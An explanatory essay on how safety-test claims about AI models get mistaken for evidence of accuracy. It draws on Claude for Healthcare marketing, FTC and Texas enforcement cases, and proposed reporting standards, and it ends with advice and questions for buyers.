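Buyers hear such assurances far more often than juries do. The brochure for the hospital's discharge tool is invented, but Claude for Healthcare is a real product, a package for hospitals, insurers and patients that Anthropic launched in January 2026. Statements about it from the company, its customers and the trade press show how easily people slip from discussing safety to discussing accuracy.

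### The launch of Claude for Healthcare

In Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency*, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, calls the company a natural fit for healthcare because its identity is "built around safety and responsibility and rigor and reproducibility". An analysis is reproducible if it gives the same result when someone repeats it, which is part of what a hospital means by reliable. Most of Anthropic's published safety tests are about misuse and the model's conduct. A listener could easily assume that a company with either safety or reproducibility must have both.

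Besides appealing to identity, Kauderer-Abrams said that healthcare has "basically no room for error", that hallucinations have serious consequences there, and that Anthropic had done a lot of work on the problem.

Two customers gave safety as a reason to choose Anthropic. Mike Reagin, chief technology officer of the hospital system Banner Health, said, "We were drawn to Anthropic's focus on AI safety." He also mentioned Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns to judge and revise its answers against written principles. The method may make a model more willing to admit that a blood result is missing, but it doesn't involve checking the model's work against patients' records. Justin Norden, co-founder of the start-up Qualified Health, said that safety is "non-negotiable in healthcare" and that Anthropic leads in building models with "strong safety foundations". His first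 remark sounds like it is about patients and his second is about models, so he may have used "safety" in two different senses.

Neither man said that Claude makes fewer mistakes than its competitors, though Banner could draw on some experience of its own. According to EMARKETER's *Anthropic debuts Claude for Healthcare as competition heats up*, Anthropic said that 85% of Banner's clinicians reported working faster and with higher accuracy. That figure reflects clinicians' impressions, and a doctor who overlooks a wrong dose will also report that the work was accurate.

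eWEEK's *Anthropic Shows Caring Side With Claude for Healthcare Launch* (2026) mentions Anthropic's "built-in safeguards against AI hallucinations" and concludes that the company is arguably positioning itself as "the more reliable choice" for regulated healthcare. Fierce Healthcare had described the work more narrowly, as methods Anthropic uses in training to reduce hallucinations. Such methods are a reason to expect fewer errors than the same model would make without them, but not fewer than OpenAI's models make, because OpenAI also trains against hallucinations. eWEEK did hedge with "arguably", and it told readers that both companies warn of mistakes.

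### Which claims had evidence behind them

None of these statements is plainly false. The table also includes two claims from Anthropic's product page, *Transform healthcare from insight to action*.

| Claim | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's identity is built around safety and rigour | Vague. The company publishes a lot of safety testing, but nobody can work out an error rate from an identity |
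| Anthropic trains its models to hallucinate less | Credible, but a hospital would still need to know how many errors remain |
| Banner's clinicians worked faster and more accurately | Some evidence that they found it useful, based on their own reports |
| Claude speeds up work "without sacrificing accuracy, safety, or compliance" | Unsupported on the page. Anthropic would need to compare the same work done with and without Claude |
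| Users can trace answers back to the source | Specific, and a hospital could check it in an afternoon |
| Claude is arguably the more reliable choice | Unsupported. eWEEK compared no error rates |

At the launch of Claude for Healthcare, the best evidence got less attention than the talk of identity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, reports Anthropic's claims that Opus 4.5, its model at the time, substantially outperformed earlier models on simulated medical and scientific tasks and gave more correct answers on tests of honesty. These claims at least concern correct answers, but they compare Claude only with its older versions. Kahn gives no scores, so a buyer would have to look up the results.

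Anthropic's later tests suggest that the problem was far from solved in January. Anthropic tested whether its models would make something up when asked to use a tool they didn't have. The next version, Opus 4.6, usually did, and in April Mythos Preview did so much less often. These results support a claim that the problem is shrinking much better than a claim that it is solved.

The product page also usefully tells customers that they can trace answers "so you can verify before you act". A hospital that takes this seriously will budget for the time its doctors spend verifying. Another customer on the same page says that Claude's performance, together with Anthropic's "reputation for responsible AI", was a decisive factor. A reputation is better suited to drawing up a shortlist than to making the final choice.

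### Claims about other developers' products

OpenAI's marketing has emphasized ability more than safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, gives examples. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". One advertising campaign showed ChatGPT helping run a 2,000-acre farm, and social media posts encouraged people to use it to manage their healthcare. According to the state, the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

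The line about experts is vague and flattering. The August version of GPT-5 hallucinated on about half of the questions in SimpleQA. A person with a doctorate would also miss many of those questions, but would probably admit not knowing more often. The complaint also quotes a more precise claim, that ChatGPT's agent beat human performance by a significant margin on "realistic data science tasks". A reader can look up the test behind that claim and decide whether those tasks resemble their own work. A hospital would learn very little from it about discharge summaries, but the claim covers only data science.

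Florida's lawyers also overgeneralize, but to argue that ChatGPT is unreliable for almost any everyday purpose. They cite an international study in which about 45% of answers to questions about world events contained errors. The study covered several chatbots and only one kind of question, so it is good evidence about using chatbots for news but weak evidence about using ChatGPT for other tasks, such as fixing a tractor.

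The complaint and the suits that followed contain allegations, not findings. Eight states sued in October under their consumer protection laws, according to Phillips's *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (2026). In November, California's attorney general accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

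Vendors that build on other companies' models can also overclaim. LexisNexis could defend the literal wording of its "hallucination-free" advertisement, which referred to linked citations. But a busy lawyer would probably have thought it covered the answers, and Stanford researchers found that about one in six answers contained hallucinations.

### Why a model's results don't carry over to a product

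Kauderer-Abrams said of Claude for Healthcare, "These are not new models or even new products." Anthropic had added connections to medical databases and patients' records. No test it had run on the models before then could show how well they worked with those connections.

One of the connections lets patients link their records to Claude through a company called HealthEx. For privacy, Claude requests only the categories that seem relevant to a question, such as medicines or recent laboratory reports, and it can ask the patient to broaden the search. Suppose a patient asks about dizziness and Claude fetches the list of medicines but not the doctor's note about a recent fall. Claude could interpret the list correctly and still give an answer that doesn't account for the fall. A test that gave the model the full record would not reveal this problem.

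The hospital's vendor makes choices of the same kind, and each can raise or lower the number of errors.

| What changes | How it could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The vendor tells the model to leave a dose blank when the record is unclear | The vendor limits summaries to one page, and the model drops a medicine to fit |
| Data | The model reads the patient's record and needs to recall less from memory | The record contains last year's list of medicines |
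| Tools | A drug database flags a tenfold overdose | A search fails and the model carries on without mentioning it |
| Model version | A newer model misreads fewer notes | The vendor switches to a cheaper model or a lower reasoning setting |
| Users | A pharmacist checks every dose | Doctors on a night shift sign without reading |

These effects can be large. In the Stanford study, the tools with a legal database hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without one, and in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra was much less consistent at its lowest reasoning setting.

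Improving the model may also help less than fixing the software around it. Suppose the model makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of summaries when it has the full record. The vendor's software loses part of the record 3% of the time, and half of those summaries contain a dangerous mistake. The product's error rate is then 0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 50%, or about 2.5%. Halving the model's error rate on full records would lower this to about 2%, while fixing the software would lower it to 1%. The vendor could not have learned from a system card that the software was the better place to start.

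### Workado's 98%

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers. One of its cases involved Workado, which sold a program for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. The program's model worked on one kind of text, but Workado sold the program for use on another. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the company's claim that the program was over 98% accurate across all types of AI-written text.

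According to the FTC, the developers of the underlying model had trained or tuned it to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. The model was right about 53% of the time on AI-written text that wasn't academic, slightly better than a coin toss. A customer who ran 100 such texts through the detector would have expected about two mistakes and got about 47.

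The FTC's final *Decision and Order* (2025) bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence and post a description of it on any web page where it makes the claim. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement. Workado neither admits nor denies the allegations.

The model may well have been good at classifying academic essays, but that would not have justified the 98% claim, because the FTC asked about the product's intended use. A vendor who quotes a model's score on medical exam questions to sell a discharge tool has the same problem.

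### Evolv's independent test

The FTC's case against Evolv concerned how the company described its testing as well as how well its weapons scanners worked. The Express scanners use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects, and over 800 American schools had them by 2024. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials increased the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

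Evolv had also promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi. The company called it "third party validation" by a "fully independent third party". According to the complaint, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv didn't disclose that it had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

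NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two versions of the report on Evolv's weapons scanner. In the 25-page public version, the scanner did relatively well at a stadium in Ohio. The 52-page version was withheld and came out only because somebody released it by mistake in response to a public records request. It showed that the scanner detected most guns but only 58% of knives, and that it missed two very small handguns on two passes.

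A federal court approved the FTC's settlement with Evolv on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), covers claims about "testing, or the results of any testing". To make such claims, Evolv needs evidence gathered objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. It must also weigh that evidence against everything else known, so it can't rely on one good report and ignore a worse one.

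The order also let some schools cancel their contracts. It excluded any school that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because that school could have seen the faults for itself.

Evolv admitted no wrongdoing. It told NBC Chicago that the FTC had objected to its old marketing and had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products. It also said that it had always encouraged customers to do their own tests, which is good advice.

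AI developers also work closely with the outsiders who test their models. Anthropic, for instance, could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2. METR disclosed this, so readers could discount the summary accordingly, which Evolv's customers had no chance to do. If the hospital's vendor writes "independently tested", the hospital should ask who designed the test, who paid for it, and whether a longer version of the report exists.

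### Pieces Technologies and the missing word

The Texas case most resembles the hospital's. Dallas-based Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product that "summarizes, charts, and drafts clinical notes". At least four large Texas hospitals were sending it live patient data. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

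The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* calls the figure an "error rate", leaving out the word "severe". The omission matters because a tool could make one severe error in 100,000 summaries and still make a minor error in one of every ten. A hospital manager who read only that article would expect a nearly perfect product.

Even with the word restored, the claim needs a lot of evidence. Suppose the company meant one severe error per 100,000 summaries. By the 3/n rule, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to that level. A hospital that writes 30,000 summaries a year would need ten years to produce that many. Fewer summaries would be enough if the company counted errors per sentence or per fact, so the hospital would need to know which unit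 the company used.

In September 2024 Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The company paid no penalty. For five years it must either define its metrics in its marketing and explain how it calculates them, or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also tell customers about its training data, the product's intended use, and known limitations and risks to patients.

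Pieces denies any wrongdoing and maintains that its hallucination rate was correct. It says that it graded hallucinations by severity using an independently developed system, and that the industry has no common one. It also complained that the agreement "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products" and that Paxton had brought safety into a dispute about a hallucination rate. That is a fair reading of the agreement, though a severe error in a clinical note endangers the patient. Paxton says in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* that hospitals must also consider whether AI products are appropriate and train their staff accordingly.

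### Enforcement since the change of administration

Under the Trump administration, the FTC has become more reluctant to restrict AI tools but has kept pursuing false claims about them. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, gives the example of Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its earlier order against the company because it no longer considered a tool unlawful merely for its potential misuse. Ferguson, who supported the Evolv settlement in full, now chairs the agency.

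In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay $930,000 in total. They had sold an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" that supposedly picked up people's conversations through their smart devices and aimed advertisements at them. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers. The FTC also accused Air AI of misrepresenting how well its service performed and how much its buyers would earn. The proposed order against Air AI includes an $18 million judgment.

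In July, the FTC also proposed a policy statement on accuracy, aimed mainly at companies that secretly steer a model away from correct answers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC treats years of AI marketing as a promise of the best answer a system can give. Ordinary hallucinations don't break that promise. But DiResta notes that a company may be deceiving its customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are, and that a disclosure in the terms of service isn't enough to correct a false impression.

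Under that approach, a vendor who tells hospitals that its summaries are almost never wrong, without having counted the errors, would take an obvious risk. "Passed rigorous safety testing" is harder to judge because it may be true, and the FTC would have to show that it was likely to mislead a reasonable buyer about something that affected the purchase. None of these cases involved a vendor who offered a developer's safety tests as proof of accuracy. Workado and Pieces made claims about accuracy, and Evolv, according to the FTC, misdescribed a test of its own product.

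### Government buyers

Public bodies can make the same mistake as hospitals, on a larger scale. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for US federal agencies, added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its purchasing schedule in August 2025. A place on the schedule gives agencies agreed terms for buying a product, but doesn't establish that a chatbot can do a particular agency's work. The same month, the GSA opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies before choosing which to adopt.

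The agency that uses an AI system is responsible for testing it, at least when the stakes are high. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and must keep monitoring it afterwards. If the agency can't inspect the model, it must test another way, such as by querying the service and examining the answers.

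The memorandum lets agencies waive these practices in some circumstances and sets no minimum accuracy. The practices also do not apply to low-stakes uses, so an office that wants help with routine emails may do no formal testing. A discharge tool in a veterans' hospital would probably count as high-impact if doctors relied on it for doses. The GSA could give that hospital the model's price, and the developer could send its system card, but the hospital would still have to test the tool on its own patients' records.

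## How to report safety tests without overclaiming

A developer can describe its tests accurately and still leave a hospital manager believing that somebody has checked the discharge summaries. Better wording is useful only if it changes what such readers believe. In studies of how people understand drug approvals, auditors' reports and labels on AI products, explanations helped in some cases but not in others.

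### What people think drug approval means

Before a manufacturer can sell a new drug, it has to show regulators that the drug works. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, it needs a well-controlled trial that finds a statistically significant difference between patients who took the drug and those who didn't. Regulators also weigh the benefits against the risks, but they have never required a benefit of a particular size. An approved drug can therefore have a small benefit and some serious side effects.

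Many people think approval means more than that. In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin published a randomised internet trial of about 3,000 people, in which 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

Schwartz and Woloshin also tested whether a short explanation would help people choose between drugs. One drug reduced heart attacks, while another was known only to improve cholesterol. After reading a 23-word explanation of benefits and unknowns, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose the drug that reduced heart attacks. In another choice, the two drugs had the same known benefits and harms, but one was new and the other had been on the market for eight years. The older drug is the safer choice, because rare side effects may emerge only after many people have taken a drug. Among people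 who weren't told this, 66% chose the new drug, compared with 47% of those who were.

The explanations clearly worked, but nearly half the people who read the one about new drugs still chose the new drug. The choices were also hypothetical, and a patient whose doctor has just recommended a drug might pay less attention to a warning.

Cherla tested which uncertainties matter most to Americans deciding about new prescription drugs. Approval based on an unvalidated surrogate endpoint had one of the two largest effects, shifting decisions by 14.6 percentage points. Such an endpoint is a substitute measure, such as a blood test result, that nobody has shown to predict how patients will fare. A hospital that treats a model's refusal of weapons requests as a sign that it summarizes accurately is also relying on an unvalidated surrogate, and its managers might react as strongly if told so.

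### What readers think auditors do

A company's auditor gives an opinion on whether its accounts are fairly presented. Readers often expect more, most commonly that the auditor would have found any fraud. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap. One remedy is to explain in the auditor's report what the auditor and the company's managers are each responsible for.

Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012), in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, tested whether explanations in an auditor's report help German auditors and people who use financial statements agree on what auditors are responsible for. Everyone read an auditor's report and a summary of the company's accounts. Some reports included the explanations required by ISA 700, an international auditing standard, and others gave only the auditor's opinion. The two groups disagreed, and the explanations did not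 reduce the disagreement.

The two groups roughly agreed on how reliable the accounts were, so the misunderstanding may have done little harm in this case. A hospital manager who misunderstands a safety test is in a worse position, because the mistake is about whether the model is reliable, which is what the manager has to decide.

The drug explanations may have worked better because they gave people information they could use to make their choice, while the auditors' explanations described auditors' duties in general. This comparison is only suggestive, since the drug trial measured choices by members of the public and the audit experiment measured beliefs, partly among professionals.

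General explanations also have few readers. In 2012 Carcello surveyed more than 300 knowledgeable users of financial statements and found that 91% did not read the standard audit report. Yet 79% wanted to know more about the significant judgements and estimates that each company's managers had made.

### Labels on AI products

A 2023 study by Scharowski and colleagues, based on 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, found that certification labels made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy but would do less for worries about how well a model performs.

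A label could have a large effect in a hospital because the stakes are high. It would help if the certifier had checked discharge summaries, but it would do harm if it certified only the developer's management procedures and the doctors stopped checking doses.

None of these experiments used a system card, so they can only suggest what would work for one. Their results support using a short, specific statement at the point where somebody makes a decision. Most reporting formats that researchers have proposed for AI are longer and more technical.

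### STREAM

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, for developers who report benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025).

A developer that follows STREAM has to name the harm behind each test and state what results would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. It must also report the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of questions and runs, and how human experts did. It must then explain how the results support its conclusion and what evidence would have changed it. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body and publish a statement from that body.

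In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against these criteria. The reports were among the most detailed at the time, but all three failed to meet the same seven criteria. For instance, no developer specified what evidence would show that its conclusions about the model's abilities were wrong. Mowshowitz later made a similar complaint about Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. STREAM came out in August, so the developers had not seen it when they wrote these reports.

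Readers need to know how a test was run to interpret its scores. In OpenAI's report, o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that asked them to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later published a recommendation to use a harder version, in which models had to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI did report which version it had used, but a reader who didn't know the difference could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

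STREAM would help a hospital manager who opened the system card. If the developer had written that a test measured help with biological weapons, the manager could see that it wasn't about insulin. But STREAM doesn't require developers to list uses that a result doesn't support, and its first version leaves out red teaming. McCaslin and colleagues also explain that it addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. If vendors advertised a model's report as "STREAM-compliant", buyers could easily take that as a sign that the model was safe, even though a developer could comply while reporting alarming results.

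### Evaluation Cards

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website that collects results other people have published. It covers more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and shows readers what information is missing. The researchers reviewed 52 papers on how to report tests and interviewed 12 people who run tests or use the results.

For each result, the site shows whether somebody could repeat the test, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether it can be compared with other scores. Each benchmark also has a short note for non-technical readers with three fields, "What it measures", "Main caveat" and "Intended for". The site does not give models grades or pass marks.

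Reuel and colleagues found large gaps in what developers and testers publish. About 96.5% of results omitted at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

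Results came only from developers more often for general ability (12.5%) and AI agents (15.1%) than for safety (0.8%). A hospital would therefore find more independent evidence on safety than on general ability and agents, where the tests are usually closer to its own work.

*Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, the EvalEval coalition's guide to its site, gives examples of what officials can responsibly write. They can report what share of a model's results came from independent testers as of a given date, or that the collection contains no safety tests for that model. The guide warns against calling a model "the safest" and against treating a missing result as a low score or as evidence of safety.

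Of the proposed formats, Evaluation Cards come closest to preventing the hospital's mistake, because a manager could look up a benchmark and read what it measures in a sentence or two. But the vendor's brochure doesn't name a benchmark, so the manager wouldn't know which one to look up. The site also describes tests of models, while the hospital is buying a product. Two of the people interviewed praised the cards, one for saving a lot of time, but the researchers haven't yet run the systematic usability tests they plan.

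Each model's page on the site has a badge showing the share of its results that are fully documented, which is 36% in the guide's example. A hurried reader might mistake this for the model's score.

### NIST's guidance

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff, though NIST hopes better testing will also help people who buy AI. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't answer every question about an AI system.

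According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST advises testers to qualify their claims, state their uncertainty and avoid overgeneralising. In February NIST followed this advice with AI 800-3, a publication on statistical methods. NIST's *New Report* explains that AI 800-3 separates a model's accuracy on the questions in one benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. A developer that reported both figures would show readers how much broader the second claim is, although neither would measure how often the model makes errors in discharge summaries.

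Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to add an explicit warning against treating accuracy as reliability. The researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily, but their reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call their findings preliminary. The models are also old now, and reliability may have caught up since, but a developer can only show this by reporting reliability separately from accuracy.

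NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals, which is closer to what a hospital needs. Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how much AI helps people do a task and is open for comment until 22 February.

The draft guide to benchmarks would make developers' claims more precise, but a vendor who didn't run the tests could still summarise them as "safety testing". The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to consider certification and the non-technical people who use test results. A guide from an international network of AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), builds on NIST's work but leaves out red teaming and the interpretation of results, and the hospital manager needs help with interpretation most.

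### Six practices for developers and vendors

A test result begins to influence decisions when somebody turns it into a claim, as *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) argues about system cards. If the developer doesn't write a clear claim, a vendor or journalist will, probably with less knowledge of the test. Six practices would make the claim harder to misuse.

Developers should report the specific result of a test instead of calling the model "safe". Kaur argues that safety benchmarks provide evidence for specific claims, and that testers should state which ones. For example, a developer could write, "Five expert teams each spent a week trying to get weapons instructions, and none succeeded." A vendor could still misuse that sentence, but would find it hard to present it as evidence that the model is reliable on insulin doses. Government testers already avoid the word "safe"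 for this reason.

They should also give the version, the scope and the date. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A buyer who knows the version and date can at least ask what has changed since then.

Developers should list what they didn't test. No list could be complete, so they should concentrate on things readers are likely to assume were tested. If hospitals are buying products that run on the model, the list should state whether anybody tested the model on clinical summaries. Otherwise, a reader of a 200-page card may reasonably assume that it covers something so important.

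Accuracy results should have their own section, so that a reader who wants an error rate can find it or see that there isn't one. Researchers at Princeton University recommend reporting reliability alongside accuracy, including whether the model can predict when it is likely to fail and how bad its failures are. They also want testers to distinguish between AI that helps a person and AI that works alone. A model with 90% accuracy might be useful to a doctor who checks every answer, but unacceptable if nobody checks them.

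Developers should state next to each result which uses it doesn't support. A test's designers usually know its limits best. OpenAI, for example, warned readers not to treat the error rates from its flagged conversations as those of ordinary use. Such warnings belong beside the number because people can easily copy a number without a caveat that appears 50 pages later.

Developers should correct public misquotations of their safety tests. A hospital manager may read only the vendor's brochure, so an accurate system card won't correct the brochure's mistakes. METR set a good example in 2024 when it explained that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. A developer could go further and require vendors who mention its tests to name the test and link to the result. But a flattering mistake helps sell the developer's model, which gives it a reason to stay silent, so regulators and journalists should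 also look out for misquotations.

### Rewriting the brochure

The vendor's brochure states that the model "passed rigorous safety testing". Suppose the developer's system card describes tests of whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks and whether it could be jailbroken. Suppose the vendor has also paid for its own small test, in which pharmacists found errors in six of 300 summaries. The vendor could then replace its sentence with the following text.

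| New text | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "The tool runs on version 2 of Model X, at its medium reasoning setting." | The hospital can check whether the developer tested the same version and setting |
| "In September 2026 the developer tested whether Model X would help with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether users could get around its refusals." | This names the tests and avoids the words "passed" and "safety" |
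| "Those tests did not measure errors in discharge summaries." | The hospital would otherwise be likely to assume that they did |
| "In October 2026, pharmacists checked 300 of the tool's summaries against patient records and found six with errors, including one missing blood thinner." | This is the evidence the hospital most needs |
| "The records came from two adult wards at one hospital and included no scanned letters." | A children's ward, or a hospital that scans its letters, will know that it needs more evidence |
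| "A doctor must check every dose before signing." | The test does not support using the tool without a doctor's check |

The vendor gives counts instead of percentages so that readers can see how small the test was. One of the 300 summaries left out a blood thinner, which is consistent with a true rate of such errors between nearly zero and almost 2%. Describing the same result in a brochure as "99.7% free of serious errors" would make it sound far more certain.

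If the vendor has room for only one sentence, it should keep the one about the pharmacists and leave out the developer's safety tests. That sentence is 23 words long, the same length as the explanation that helped people choose between the heart drugs.

A vendor that has done no tests of its own would have to write, "We have not measured how often the tool makes mistakes." Few vendors would publish this, but a hospital would learn more from it than from the original sentence.

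### Objections to careful reporting

Disclaimers can protect companies better than they protect users. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT's warnings helped the company win. A vendor could put "not tested for clinical use" in small print while its sales staff assured hospitals that the tool was safe. A general warning that the AI may make mistakes shifts responsibility to users without helping them find the mistakes. A specific result is more useful. A doctor who learns that the tool has left out a blood thinner can check for missing blood thinners. But a specific result also protects the vendor less, because an injured patient could use it as evidence that the vendor knew of the problem. This gives some vendors a reason to stay vague, so buyers and regulators may have to demand specific results.

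People may also ignore long caveats, just as most users of financial statements ignored the standard audit report. Adding ten pages of limitations to a system card would probably do little to help the hospital. The drug trial suggests that a short explanation can work if people see it when they are choosing, so the main limitation should appear in the same paragraph as the claim. The card should still include the full list for experts and opposing lawyers, who will read it.

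Too much caution can hide information. If a developer attaches the same warning to every result, readers can't tell strong evidence from weak. A hospital might then ignore a good test of medical summaries along with an irrelevant test of jailbreaks, and reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its tired doctors. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside experts need thorough reports to avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. Missing information can also make a model look less capable. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder version of one of the tests.

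An honest vendor may also lose business to a less honest one. A vendor whose brochure reports six errors in 300 summaries looks worse than a rival that mentions only rigorous testing, even if the rival's tool makes 20. Careful wording alone can't solve this problem, but buyers can reduce it by asking every vendor the same questions.

### Five questions about any test

1. What did the testers measure, and is it what I have to decide about? A judge with a disputed scan needs to know how often the tool misreads such scans. If the testers measured something else, the judge needs to see evidence that connects the two.

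2. Did they test the version, settings and product that people will use? An official who is approving a chatbot for a benefits office should ask about the chatbot itself, including its instructions and data, and whether anything has changed since the test.

3. How many cases did they try, how did they choose them, and what counted as a failure? "No errors" could mean no errors in 20 easy records that the vendor picked, or in 3,000 that a hospital picked at random.

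4. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who could change the report? A developer's own results can be perfectly good evidence, but a buyer should know that they are the developer's own, and should ask whether a longer or less favourable version exists.

5. What did they leave untested, and which uses do they advise against? If the vendor can't answer, the hospital can put the question to the developer, or have its pharmacists check a few hundred summaries before any patient goes home with one.
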